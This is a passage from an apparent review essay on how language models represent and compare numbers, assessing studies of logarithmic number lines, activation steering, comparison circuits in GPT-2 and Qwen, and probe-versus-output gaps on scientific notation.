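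A much cruder procedure predicts almost the same figures for comparison. There are 59 pairs of three-digit numbers in the exact ratio 14/15, and their first digits differ in 22 of them. A model that compared only the first digits, and guessed when they matched, would score

(22 + 37/2)/59 ≈ .69

When one number is half the other, their first digits always differ, so the first-digit rule would score 1. The rule's match with .97 and .68 could be partly luck, since it depends on which pairs the researchers drew, but it shows that a ratio effect is weak evidence for a compressed number line. Matched prompts could separate the two explanations. For example, the pairs 378 and 405, and 364 and 390, both have a ratio of 14/15. A logarithmic line with constant noise predicts equal accuracy on them, while the first-digit rule is correct on the first pair and at chance on the second.

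### The layout of 26 numbers

Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, combined behavioural tests, analysis of representational geometry and interventions, and registered the hypotheses and analyses before collecting data. The main models were Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, and Cacioli later added Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

For the geometry, Cacioli put 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000 into five sentences such as "The number 70 is a quantity", averaged each number's hidden states over the sentences, and measured the distances between all 325 pairs. Three formulas competed to explain those distances. One used the difference between the numbers and one the difference between their logarithms. The third used a power of each number:

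d = a + b|n₁^β − n₂^β|

Here a and b are constants. When β is 1, the numbers are evenly spaced, and as β approaches 0, the spacing becomes logarithmic.

The logarithmic formula fitted better than even spacing at all 16 layers in the second half of both main models. In Llama's best layers it accounted for 83 to 88 per cent of the variation in distances, compared with 14 to 32 per cent for even spacing, and β was about 0.01. The logarithmic formula also fitted better at every Qwen layer examined, but outside the final layer it accounted for no more than 54 per cent of the variation.

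Cacioli tested two other explanations for the layout, digit count and word frequency. The number of digits accounted for only 8 to 15 per cent of the variation, while logarithmic size accounted for 55 to 63 per cent. A set of 26 nouns that matched the numbers in frequency showed no comparable gradient, so word frequency alone doesn't explain the layout.

The choice of numbers is a bigger problem. They were 1 to 10, 15, the tens from 20 to 90, and then 100, 150, 200, 300, 500, 700 and 1,000. Sixteen of them end in 0, and 15 is the only other number above 9. A circle of period 10, like Levy and Geva's digit circles, would put all sixteen at the same point, so this set can hardly reveal one. Such a circle could also look like compression, because it would place the large numbers close together while keeping 1 to 9 apart. Cacioli planned to search for periodic codes only if the three formulas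 fitted badly, and did not run the search because they fitted well. But a good logarithmic fit doesn't rule out a smaller periodic code alongside it.

Cacioli's follow-up, *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, used consecutive numbers and found a less smooth number line. In all six models tested, numbers on opposite sides of 10 were further apart than their logarithms predict. Whether a pair crossed that boundary explained an additional 5 to 27 per cent of the variation in distance, depending on the model.

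The jump at 100 was larger. Among the numbers from 70 to 130, logarithmic distance correlated with the actual distances at no more than .44 in Llama and .14 in Mistral. Adding a fixed extra distance for crossing 100 raised these correlations to .68 and .32. So the compressed line has steps where numbers gain a digit, and testing only a few widely spaced numbers makes it look smoother than it is.

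### Weber fractions and comparison errors

To test behaviour, Cacioli asked the models which of two expressions stood for the larger number, for example "three dozen" or "twenty-eight". Each model answered 1,500 such questions, in which the ratio of the two numbers ranged from 1.05 to 3.

| Model | Accuracy | Weber fraction | 95% interval | Better predictor of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 78.5% | .20 | .04 to .36 | Ratio |
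| Mistral | 74.8% | .53 | not given | Absolute difference |
| Qwen | 83.9% | .18 | .04 to 1.53 | Ratio |

Cacioli puts the human range at .10 to .25, which includes the estimates for Llama and Qwen. But Qwen's interval is wide, and is consistent with needing a difference of anywhere from 4 to 153 per cent. The registered hypothesis required a ratio effect in both main models, so it failed.

Llama's accuracy also varies with ratio in a way that doesn't look very human, which its Weber fraction doesn't show. Someone who compares numbers on a logarithmic line with bell-shaped noise, and is right 75 per cent of the time at a ratio of 1.20, would be right about 57 per cent of the time at a ratio of 1.05 and almost 100 per cent at a ratio of 3. Llama did much better at 1.05, with 75 per cent, but worse at 3, with 89 per cent, so many of its errors probably have some other source, such as misreading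 one of the expressions.

When the questions used ordinary digits, the errors largely disappeared for Llama and Qwen, which both scored 99.9 per cent. Mistral scored exactly 50 per cent because it favoured one answer position regardless of the numbers. Since Mistral's internal layout of numbers was as logarithmic as Llama's, Cacioli concluded that Mistral had the representation but could not use it to compare numbers.

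The supposedly broken readout is probably an effect of the prompt. Mistral scored 74.8 per cent on the harder questions in the same study, and both main models scored above 97 per cent on the digit comparisons that Cacioli used for steering. In the follow-up, the same version of Mistral scored at least 99.9 per cent when asked which of two numbers was larger, with the order of the options balanced. Cacioli's original prompts had also produced 50 per cent accuracy until Cacioli added explicit labels to the options.

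Cacioli makes a similar claim about durations and distances. The hidden states for these quantities also had a logarithmic layout, yet Llama and Mistral compared the quantities at chance. But the questions mixed units, such as 1 year and 200 days, so a model that could compare durations might still fail because it couldn't convert the units. The registered plan called for a single-unit version if equal quantities in different units had dissimilar hidden states. They did, but Cacioli didn't run that version and accepts that this limits the claim. The mixed units also weaken the geometric result. Longer durations came in larger units, so a model that only grouped seconds, minutes, hours and days in order would have a roughly logarithmic layout.

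### Steering along the magnitude direction

To test whether the models use the layout, Cacioli trained a linear probe to predict a number's logarithm, then pushed hidden states along the probe's direction. The probe had 4,096 weights and only 26 numbers to fit, so it fitted perfectly at every layer, and it could have done the same with shuffled labels. Cacioli confirmed that the direction roughly matched the main axis along which the numbers varied, but many other directions would have fitted equally well.

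The registered test failed. It used digit comparisons, on which both models were already so accurate that steering could hardly change anything. Cacioli then tried again with the expressions. At layer 5 of Llama, steering shifted the probability of an answer by 2.8 percentage points on average, 4.1 times as much as steering in random directions. At layer 23, where the logarithmic layout was clearest, the ratio was only 1.2. Cacioli concludes that the layers with the clearest geometry aren't the ones that compare the numbers.

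The paper's text gives the layer-23 effect as 1.1 points, but its table gives 0.1, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The ratio of 1.2 fits either figure, depending on the size of the random effect. The discrepancy matters because 1.1 points would be about two fifths of the effect at layer 5. The contrast between layers was also weaker in Mistral, with ratios of 2.9 at layer 13 and 2.3 at layer 22.

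Late steering might fail for simpler reasons. The probe learned its direction from hidden states at the number's own position, but attention moves information about the number to the end of the prompt, after which changes at the original position have little effect on the answer. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (Zhu, Dai and Sui, 2024) reports this in Mistral-7B during addition. Replacing the hidden states at the numbers strongly affected the answer before layer 14 but hardly at all after layer 20, while replacing the state at the last token showed the opposite pattern. If Cacioli steered at the number's position, we should expect the weak result at layer 23.

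Zhu and colleagues found that the words after a number contain information about its value, yet patching those words has almost no effect on the answer. Cacioli cites them as having also found that late layers store numbers without using them, but their remark was about token positions, not layers. Zhu and colleagues' steering worked best at layers 14 to 19, where pushing the state at the end of the prompt made the model give a larger sum in 73 per cent of cases. This measure is loose because any larger answer counted as a success. In one example, the answer went from 6,455 to 12,515.

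Cacioli's follow-up repeated the contrast between early and late layers using a direction that separates numbers below 10 from the rest. Another weakness of its method is that the steering push was proportional to the size of the probe's weights. Those weights shrink as the two groups move apart, because smaller weights are then enough to distinguish them. If the gap doubles, the weights and the push both halve, so the push covers only a quarter as much of the gap. Steering could therefore weaken at the layers with the clearest separation even if the model relied on the direction just as much. Even at layer 23, the effect was 34 times that of random directions.

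Hindupur and colleagues found that Qwen's comparisons largely depend on a straight direction, which is another reason not to conclude that models make no use of their number geometry.

### Whether the line is logarithmic or linear

Cacioli also tried to resolve an apparent conflict between two earlier studies. AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, argued that models space numbers on a compressed scale. They gave models a few equations such as "12=12", followed by a new number and an equals sign, and recorded the hidden state at the final equals sign. They then applied *principal component analysis* (PCA) to these states, which finds the direction along which they vary most without using the numbers' values.

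They used numbers grouped around powers of ten and fitted the steps between the groups' average positions with the formula αβ^i, where i counts the steps. On an evenly spaced line, the steps between 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 are 90, 900 and 9,000, so β is 10. On a logarithmic line, all the steps are equal, so β is 1. A β below 1 means compression stronger than logarithmic. This β is a different quantity from Cacioli's exponent.

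The table compares their PCA results with those from *partial least squares* (PLS), which chooses a direction that tracks the numbers' actual values.

| Model | β with PCA | β with PLS |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.54 | 4.65 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.05 | 14.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.14 | 2.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.33 | 1.93 |

Every model's number line looks less compressed with PLS than with PCA. AlQuabeh and colleagues prefer PCA because PLS uses the numbers' values to choose its direction and so may distort the spacing. PCA is a reasonable choice for studying how the states vary overall, but a later layer could extract numbers from either direction. The PCA result for Llama-3.1-8B barely shows a number line, since the order of the numbers along the PCA direction had a correlation of only .41 with their true order.

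In a control with random strings of letters, PCA put the strings roughly in order of length in Pythia and Mistral, with β at 0.53 and 0.60, so length alone can create a compressed line. Because numbers gain one digit with each power of ten, an axis that only counted digits would look logarithmic in this experiment. The number line accounted for more of the variation than the letter line in every model, so numbers have some extra structure, but the experiment can't show how much of the compression comes from length.

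In the title of Zhu and colleagues' paper, "linearly" describes how a probe can read a number's value. It doesn't mean that the values are evenly spaced, though the title can sound that way. They trained linear probes to predict log₂(x), rather than x, on addition problems with numbers of 2 to 10 digits. If a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries gives a number's logarithm, the numbers are spaced logarithmically along the direction defined by the weights. Zhu and colleagues chose the logarithm to handle the wide range of values, and didn't test whether x itself would have worked better.

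Zhu and colleagues' probes recovered a logarithm, so their results agree with a logarithmic number line. Cacioli wrongly reports that they found linear targets to work better than logarithmic ones. The explanation proposed for this supposed finding is that the line is logarithmic overall but straight enough over short stretches for a linear probe to work. That explanation isn't needed, and a range from 10 to nearly 10 billion isn't a short stretch.

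These probes recover size only roughly. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) reports an R² above .998 for log₂ values in Mistral-7B, and Zhu and colleagues' probes also scored very highly. Over a range as wide as theirs, though, a probe typically wrong by a factor of 1.4 would still have an R² of about .997. Their probes came within 1 per cent of the true value less than half the time at every layer. The predictions mostly followed the number's length in the first layer of Llama-2-7B and became more accurate towards the middle of the network.

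The model also may not use the value that a probe can read. When Mistral added 5,678 and 1,234, Zhu and colleagues replaced the hidden state at the 6 with the state at the second 9 in 9,999. A probe can read the value 99 from that state, because it encodes the digits so far. But the answer changed to 7,212, the sum of 5,978 and 1,234, so the replacement had changed only the 6 to a 9. This fits Levy and Geva's separate digit codes better than the idea that the model adds positions on a line.

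### From compressed spacing to errors

The strongest evidence linking layout to accuracy comes from comparing models. Awad, Elshehaby and colleagues studied nine base models in *Pretraining Numerical Frequency and Number-Line in Language Models* and found that those with less compressed number lines compared numbers more accurately. Number lines were also less compressed in models whose training text contained relatively more large numbers. But exposure to large numbers could separately improve comparison and reduce compression, so this correlation doesn't show that compression causes errors.

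Compression can cause errors only if the positions on the line are also noisy. Cacioli (2026), in *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise*, measured how much each number's hidden state varied across the five sentences. Along Llama's main magnitude axis, this spread fell as the numbers grew, roughly in proportion to n^−0.19. In people and animals, noise grows in proportion to the quantity (an exponent of 1), so Cacioli calls the models' pattern the opposite of the biological one.

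The comparison with 1 seems mistaken, because that exponent belongs to an evenly spaced line. On a logarithmic line, a constant spread means that uncertainty grows with the number. A shift of 0.1 is a change of about 5 at 50 and about 50 at 500. The right benchmark is therefore 0. An exponent of −0.19 means that Llama's spread shrinks to about a quarter between 1 and 1,000. If this spread caused errors, pairs of large numbers should be easier to compare than pairs of small ones with the same ratio. Shaki and colleagues' result with the word "hundred" is consistent with this, though it comes from a different model. But the spread comes from differences between sentences, and the model's representation of a number doesn't vary randomly within a single prompt. Cacioli also found that the spread closely followed how often each number occurs in text, perhaps because common numbers appear in more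 varied contexts.

The internal evidence confirms that these models lay numbers out in a compressed way, with additional steps at 10 and 100. Whether this layout causes the ratio effect remains untested. Compression alone can't produce the effect, because Llama and Qwen had the same kind of layout when they compared digits almost perfectly. A better test would patch only the magnitude of 69 into a comparison of 64 and 61. The first digits would stay the same, so if the model compares positions on a compressed line, its confidence should rise by the amount the new ratio predicts.

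## Picking the larger of two numbers

When a model reliably names the larger of two numbers, it is natural to conclude that it compares their magnitudes. This claim requires only that the model represents both sizes and compares them, so it is weaker than the claim about a compressed number line, which also concerns how the model spaces the numbers. The evidence has improved a lot since 2023. The best evidence comes from one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and largely supports the claim for numbers that are far apart.

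### Year spans in GPT-2

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which a two-digit number above 32 should complete. Their score, which ranges from −1 to 1, is the total probability of all later years minus that of all other years. GPT-2 small averaged 0.82 over 10,000 sentences. A model that always predicted 99 would score even higher, so they also checked whether the probabilities rise sharply just after the start year, and found that they do.

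The circuit was found using *path patching*, which feeds a component the values from another prompt, but only along a chosen route to the output. The other prompt was the same sentence with a start year ending in 01. A component that normally raises the probability of every year after 32 would then raise it for every year after 01, and the score would fall.

In the circuit, seven attention heads in layers 5 to 9 copy the start year to the end of the sentence, and the MLPs in layers 8 to 11 turn it into a preference for later years. The score was still 0.73 when everything outside the circuit received the 01 sentence, but it dropped to −0.37 when the circuit received that sentence instead.

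No single neuron in these MLPs can compute "greater than", because the correct pattern of scores for the output years has to shift with the start year. Each neuron adds a fixed pattern to those scores, and its activation only scales that pattern. Many neurons can compute it together, and the ten most important of the 3,072 neurons in layer 10 add up to a rough version of it.

When the heads' outputs are plotted along their two main directions of variation, the start years run clockwise from low to high. GPT-2 might compare years by their positions on this arc, but Hanna and colleagues say that their experiments "struggle to prove this causally". Removing those two directions hardly changed the score, and erasing the linearly recoverable information about the year from the heads' outputs only lowered it to 0.65. The researchers also couldn't rule out a lookup table, in which the heads' outputs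 identify the start year and the MLPs raise the probability of the years they have memorised as later.

Other prompts suggest that the circuit does something narrower than comparing numbers. GPT-2 uses it correctly for sentences about price ranges, but also uses it for "ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17", where YY stands for two digits, and wrongly predicts a later year. The circuit could correctly complete "17YY is smaller than 17", but GPT-2 uses other components for that prompt and repeats YY. These results narrow the attribution to a mechanism for continuing certain texts with a higher number, which GPT-2 sometimes uses when the number should be lower. Hanna and colleagues place this mechanism between memorisation and generalisation.

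Their circuit also doesn't carry over neatly to other models. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, ran the same task on three models with about a billion active parameters, and each chose a later year 99.6 per cent of the time. In each model, Xu replaced the outputs of the five heads that attended most strongly from the end of the sentence to the start year with averages. Accuracy fell by 69 percentage points in Pythia, 5 in OLMoE and less than 1 in OLMo. The OLMo heads still had some effect, as the gap between the logits of later and earlier years shrank from 5.0 to about 3.0. In OLMoE, removing a different set of heads, which attend to the previous token, did slightly more damage than removing the five.

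Models with identical accuracy can therefore differ internally, but these heads only move the start year to where the model uses it. The three models could still compare years in the same way after that. Xu's accuracy measure is also lenient because it accepts any later year, so a model that always answered 99 would get a perfect score.

### Birth years and latitudes

El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, asked models to compare numbers that don't appear in the prompt, for example by asking whether Cristiano was born before Messi. A model that answers by comparing magnitudes must first recall both birth years. The researchers tested Llama-3-8B on birth years, death years and latitudes, and repeated the birth-year experiments on Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They kept only people and places whose number the model could give when asked directly.

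Even so, Llama was right only about 75 per cent of the time on births and deaths and 56 per cent on latitudes, using the best of ten prompts for each. With the worst prompts, it scored at or below chance. A model can therefore recall both numbers when asked for them separately and still fail to compare them correctly.

El-Shangiti and colleagues then applied partial least squares to the hidden states at the end of each name to find directions that track the numbers. Five directions accounted for more than 80 per cent of the variation in each attribute. Adding a multiple of the first direction at the second name changed the answer more often than adding a random direction, though only in roughly the first half of the layers. For latitudes, the advantage over a random direction was small.

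They conclude that the models first extract the two numbers and then use these directions to answer. The steering results support little beyond the claim that the directions affect the answer. The measure counts any change of answer, even though making the second person younger should change it only one way. A stricter measure would count only changes consistent with the new birth year. The experiment also doesn't show how the model brings the two recalled years together, the step that would make this a comparison.

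### How Qwen compares two numbers

Hindupur and colleagues traced that step in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their prompt gives one solved example, then an unfinished sentence such as "The maximum of 60 and 10 is". Qwen was right on all 8,010 ordered pairs of different two-digit numbers. With no errors to analyse, the evidence has to come from patching.

The paper's example uses two prompts, one with 60 and 10 and the other with 3 and 10. Qwen normally answers 10 to the second prompt. Suppose a patch from the first prompt makes it treat the first number as if it were 60. If Qwen computed the larger value and wrote it down, it would now answer 60, but it answers 3. The patch makes it choose the first position, and it then writes the number actually there. So the model computes the position of the larger number, "first" or "second", rather than its value. In the main experiments, which used two-digit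 numbers, patching from 99 and 61 into 12 and 61 likewise produced 12.

This test is demanding because the smaller number is the wrong answer to the prompt, so an unpatched model would be unlikely to give it. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) here is the share of 400 new prompts on which the patched model begins its answer with the first digit of that smaller number.

The computation begins at the last digit of each number, the first position where the whole number is available to the model. After layer 13, the state at the first number represents its size along a direction, u, with larger numbers further along it. Head 14 in layer 14 attends to the first number, whatever its value, and copies this information to the second number's position.

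If both magnitudes ended up on the same direction there, the model would only have their total, and 60 and 10 would look the same as 10 and 60. But the head writes the first number along a new direction, v₁, which is almost at right angles to v₂, the direction that holds the second number. The relevant part of the state is then the sum

x = v₁f₁(y₁) + v₂f₂(y₂)

where y₁ and y₂ are the two numbers, and the functions f₁ and f₂ turn each number into a distance along its direction. These functions needn't space the numbers evenly. If we pretend that they leave the numbers unchanged, then 3 and 10 give x = 3v₁ + 10v₂. Patching the v₁ part from the other prompt gives 60v₁ + 10v₂, which is exactly the sum for 60 and 10. Later layers therefore treat the first number as the larger one, but when the model writes the answer it still finds a 3 in the prompt.

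Each pair of numbers is a point on a plane, and a straight line separates pairs whose first number is larger from pairs whose second number is larger. To test whether the model uses the plane this way, Hindupur and colleagues set the two coordinates to the average values for chosen numbers, from 15 to 95 in steps of 10. The model's preference for the first number changed across the plane roughly as expected from the line. This is better evidence than most steering experiments provide, because both coordinates stay within the range that real numbers produce.

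Qwen divides the comparison among several neurons, although a single neuron could in principle apply that straight line to the whole plane. Some neurons in layer 14's MLP compare the two numbers only within a limited range, while others just respond when the numbers fall in a certain region. Neurons in layer 15 combine these signals and respond positively when the second number is larger and negatively otherwise. The study picked out 12 of the 37,888 neurons in the two layers, six in each. Holding these 12 at their unpatched values made patches to the plane much less effective. GPT-2 also spreads "greater than" over many neurons, none of which computes it alone.

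The layer-15 neurons write their result along one direction as a near-binary signal. The table gives the IIA for patches at each stage. In the first column of results, the two prompts differ in the first number, and in the second column they differ in the second number.

| What the patch replaces | First number differs | Second number differs |
|---|---|---|
| u, at the first number, after layer 13 | .94 | – |
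| Whole state, at the first number, after layer 13 | .07 | – |
| Whole state, at the second number, after layer 13 | .00 | .98 |
| v₁, in the output of head 14 | .46 | .00 |
| v₁, in the state just before layer 14's MLP | .71 | – |
| v₂, after layer 13 | .00 | .79 |
| v₁ and v₂, patched separately | .68 | .89 |
| The plane of v₁ and v₂, just before layer 14's MLP | .81 | .95 |
| Whole state, at the second number, after layer 14 | .83 | .99 |
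| Answer direction, after layer 15 | 1.00 | .66 |

The third row shows that nothing at the second number's position before layer 14 can make the model pick the first number, which fits the claim that this layer brings the two numbers together. Head 14 probably isn't the only head involved, since patching v₁ in its output works 46 per cent of the time, while patching everything that has reached that direction works 71 per cent of the time. The most convincing result is that patching the plane, which has only 2 of the state's 3,584 dimensions, works almost as well as replacing the whole state.

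The .94 for u is even higher, but it deserves less weight because replacing the whole state at the same place, which includes u, works only 7 per cent of the time. This is the pattern that Tanyel and Ayvaz warned about, so .94 overstates how much the first number's position normally contributes. Hindupur and colleagues note that patching one direction can have a larger effect than patching the whole state, and they treat the whole-state result as a reference rather than a ceiling. At the second number's position, none of the patches to v₁, v₂ or the plane exceeds the whole-state patch.

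The answer direction was trained on prompts in which the first number changed. It works every time on those prompts, but only 66 per cent of the time when the second number changes. A pure signal for "the first number is larger" should work equally well in both cases.

Whole-state patches also show how Qwen writes its answer. When the researchers patched the state at the last digit of 70 into a prompt with 55 and 33, the model answered 30, with the 3 coming from 33 and the 0 from the patch. Across all prompts where the second number changed, patching the whole state after layer 14 produced the complete smaller number only 12 per cent of the time, while patching the plane did so 94 per cent of the time. So the plane affects which number the model chooses without changing the digits it copies. Magnitude can be fairly rough in such a system, because the model uses it only to choose between the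 numbers and not to write them.

### Three numbers

With three numbers, Qwen appears to repeat the procedure as it goes along. At the second number it compares the first two, and at the third it adds up three magnitudes along three directions:

x = v₁f₁(y₁) + v₂f₂(y₂) + v₃f₃(y₃)

Head 14 again brings in the first number, and head 18 of the same layer brings in the second. Neurons in layers 14 and 15 compute whether the third number is the largest so far. The model stores the result as a yes-or-no flag, as it does at the second number. For 40, 70 and 20, the flag is "yes" at 70 and "no" at 20.

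These flags are enough to find the maximum, which is always the last number with a "yes", or the first number if none has one. Hindupur and colleagues suggest that the model uses the flags this way, but they didn't establish it. They did find an attention head in layer 20 that attends from the end of the prompt to the largest number.

The evidence for three numbers is weaker than for two. Patches at the third number's position rarely changed the answer when the first or second number differed, so the study had to measure how far the patches shifted the logits. Changing the second number had little effect at that position, probably because the model had already compared it with the first.

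### Close pairs and other limits

Hindupur and colleagues patched only pairs of numbers that had different first digits and differed by more than 10, so their results don't rule out the first-digit explanation. The direction u might mainly encode the tens digit, and the model might use something else to compare 37 and 34, which share a tens digit.

Some of the evidence does include close pairs. The researchers mapped the responses of the 12 neurons over a grid of numbers without restricting the first digits, and they describe some of the layer-15 neurons as tracking the correct comparison almost perfectly. But a neuron could be wrong on many pairs that share a first digit and still look nearly perfect overall. A direct test would repeat the earlier example, patching 37 into a comparison of 34 and 36, but patch only v₁. The shared 3 needn't prevent this, because the study already scores complete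 answers as well as first digits.

Another concern is that u, v₁ and the answer direction all come from distributed alignment search (DAS), which can find shortcuts. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured how often this happens by adding hidden pathways to four models, including Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways are inactive on the test prompts, so the models behave as before. Switching the pathways off shows which patches relied on them. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", when the pathways left visible traces in individual neurons, they accounted for most of the effect in 81 to 100 per cent of DAS's successes.

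Among unmodified models, Liu and Chen found almost no sign of such shortcuts in GPT-2 and Pythia. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 per cent of successes on a grammar task depended on unusual activity later in the network, but this was at the last token and with a version of DAS that they had prevented from using the genuine direction. The comparison study didn't restrict DAS in this way, and part of its evidence doesn't depend on DAS. The direction v₂ is the one along which the states at the second number vary most, so it wasn't selected for its effect on the answer. Even so, it would be worth applying Liu and Chen's test here, by keeping the later neurons within their normal ranges and checking whether patching still produces the same answers.

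Patching these components is sufficient to change the answer, but Hindupur and colleagues do not claim that the components are necessary, since the model might solve the task another way without them. They also studied only one model and one operation. For three-digit numbers, they repeated only the first stage, where u had an IIA of .86 in one training run and .80 in another.

Within these limits, the internal evidence confirms that Qwen compares magnitudes. Its hidden states contain information about the sizes of both numbers, and changing that information changes the answer in the predicted way. It is still unknown whether the representation explains the model's mistakes, because Qwen made none on two-digit numbers.

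Qwen compares two numbers by combining many local comparisons rather than applying a single rule. It doesn't need the curve on which its number states lie to do this, although other tasks such as addition may use curved or helical codes. At the first number, even the direction of greatest variation had little effect on the answer, so the researchers had to search for u. This weak effect may partly explain why Hanna and colleagues saw so little change when they removed the main directions in GPT-2.

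### Quantities with units

The attribution becomes less accurate once the numbers have units. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* asked seven Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. The answer depends on whether this sum is positive or negative:

(log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the numbers and s₁ and s₂ are the sizes of their units. In base-10 logarithms, the numbers contribute 1.96 in favour of 110 cm and the units contribute −2. The total is −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly larger. The models were accurate when the total was far from zero and much less accurate when it was close to zero.

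A noisy comparison of magnitudes would produce the same drop, as with the ratio effects in ordinary comparisons. To distinguish the two explanations, the study tried to predict how strongly Qwen3-4B preferred one length to the other. When the total was within 0.2 of zero, its exact value explained only 2 per cent of the variation in this preference. Two crude cues (which number is larger and which unit is larger) explained 76 per cent. The model seems to weigh these cues against each other, which works well until they nearly cancel out.

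The study also used DAS to compare two hypotheses about the model's internal variables. Patches based on the difference between the numbers and the difference between the units gave the predicted answer more often than patches based on the two complete lengths. This supports the idea that the model keeps numbers and units apart. It doesn't show that the model uses them crudely, because adding the two exact differences would always give the right answer. The evidence for crude cues therefore comes from the predictions of behaviour. The subspace for each difference also had 512 dimensions, compared with one for each number in Hindupur and colleagues' study.

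## Failing to compare numbers written in different notations

To see that 5.7 × 10² is smaller than 580, a model has to combine 5.7 with its exponent, much as it has to combine a number with its unit. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters often get such questions wrong. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) argue that these models still know how big the numbers are, because a simple classifier can find the right answer in their hidden states.

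### Answers and classifiers

Yuchi and colleagues generated 11,200 pairs of numbers with 2 to 9 digits and rewrote one number in each pair in scientific notation. They tested seven open models on 1,600 of these pairs, giving them one solved example and then asking which number was larger. They also trained a linear classifier on 8,000 other pairs to predict whether the first number was larger from the hidden state at the end of the question. The last two columns show how often the models themselves answered correctly after two kinds of further training.

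| Model | Answers | Classifier | Answers after fine-tuning | With added probe loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 50.8% | 98.4% | 94.4% | 94.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.0% | 96.4% | 95.7% | 99.3% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 53.4% | 93.5% | 87.8% | 90.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.1% | 94.8% | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8% | 95.6% | 86.7% | 89.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2% | 97.4% | 84.1% | 95.2% |
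| Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 98.9% | 96.2% | 99.0% |
| Average | 57.3% | 96.4% | 91.6% | 94.8% |

When both numbers were in the same notation, the models made no mistakes. GPT-4.1, a much stronger model whose hidden states OpenAI doesn't release, scored 94 per cent on pairs in mixed notation. It made mistakes at all ratios, but especially when the two numbers were close. Even with five solved examples, the small models scored at about chance when the numbers were within roughly 7 per cent of each other, while GPT-4.1 and its smaller version scored 75 to 85 per cent. The numbers 5.7 × 10² and 580 differ by less than 2 per cent, so this pair is among the hardest.

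Some newer models still have trouble with scientific notation. *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (Atta-Duncan, 2026) rewrote the numbers in 1,000 word problems about adding large volumes in scientific notation. Accuracy fell by 9.6 and 11.3 percentage points for two compressed versions of Qwen3.5-9B and by about 1 point for GPT-OSS-20B, but didn't fall for Mistral Small 4. Many other apparent failures came from the scoring program, which didn't accept answers in the form 5.7 × 10².

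### Answering by position

Llama-2 and Mistral nearly always named the second number, so their scores of 50 per cent are little evidence of how well they grasp numbers. When Yuchi and colleagues swapped the two numbers in the solved example, Llama-2 switched completely to the other position and Mistral switched partly, so both models seem to have copied the position of the example's answer. (The paper's description puts that answer second before the swap, but its printed prompts put it first, so one of these is presumably a mistake.) Adding more examples, with the right answer alternating between positions, removed the bias in both models.

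This looks like a failure to take up the task, but the same models had no trouble with numbers in a single notation. Both observations make sense if a model's preference has two parts:

s = c(a, b) + k

In the equation s = c(a, b) + k, s is the log-probability of naming the first number minus that of naming the second, c(a, b) depends on the sizes of the two numbers, and k is a constant preference for one position. The model names the first number when s is above 0. If k is −5 and c varies between −2 and 2, the model always names the second number, even though s is higher when the first number is larger than when it is smaller. When both numbers are in the same notation, c may be large enough to outweigh k.

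Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found this pattern in a logic task. Qwen3-0.6B answered "YES" to all 1,200 questions, half of which called for "NO". A linear probe ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one 96 per cent of the time. But the gap between the model's logits for "YES" and "NO" also ranked them correctly 89 per cent of the time. Moving the threshold for a "YES" raised accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent, and giving the model four worked examples had almost the same effect. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe ranked conclusions hardly better than the logits.

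The same check would be easy to run on Mistral. Its answers contain several tokens, so a researcher would need to compare the probabilities of the two complete answers and check whether the difference depends on which number is larger. If it does, most of what the classifier found was already available in the output probabilities, but the model's preference for the second position hid it.

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, suggest a more general test that trains one decoder on the hidden state and another on the output scores, using the same examples. Only a reliable advantage for the hidden-state decoder would suggest that the model loses information when it produces its scores. They tried this on Pythia-1.4B with a task that required remembering which item belonged to which name, and detected no such advantage on the fully trained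 model's errors.

### Eight thousand examples against one

The classifier learned from 8,000 labelled pairs, while the model was given only one example before answering. Liu, Casper and colleagues (*Cognitive Dissonance*, 2023) pointed out the same imbalance in research on whether models know that statements are true. When they fine-tuned GPT2-XL on the questions, its answers were more accurate than a probe of the original model by 6.9 and 4.0 percentage points on two datasets, and less accurate by 1.7 points on a third.

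The fine-tuning results in the table allow a similar comparison, since the models were trained on the same 8,000 pairs as the classifiers. After fine-tuning, the average accuracy gap between the classifiers and the models' answers shrinks from 39 points to 5, and Llama-3.1's answers become more accurate than its classifier. This comparison isn't perfectly fair either, because fine-tuning changes the model, whereas the classifier uses hidden states that already exist.

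Not every such gap is an effect of training, though. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you*, asked which words a speaker would stress in a sentence. Their probe of Qwen3.8 27B scored 66.7 per cent, against 62.9 per cent for the same probe on the embedding layer, which encodes each word without its context. Both probes had the same training, so the difference must come from what the model computed. The model's own answers reached only 62.0 per cent with 500 examples in the prompt, and recalibrating them didn't close the gap. Yuchi and colleagues stopped at five examples, so we don't know how much of their gap would remain with 500.

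### Comparisons that the classifier could make itself

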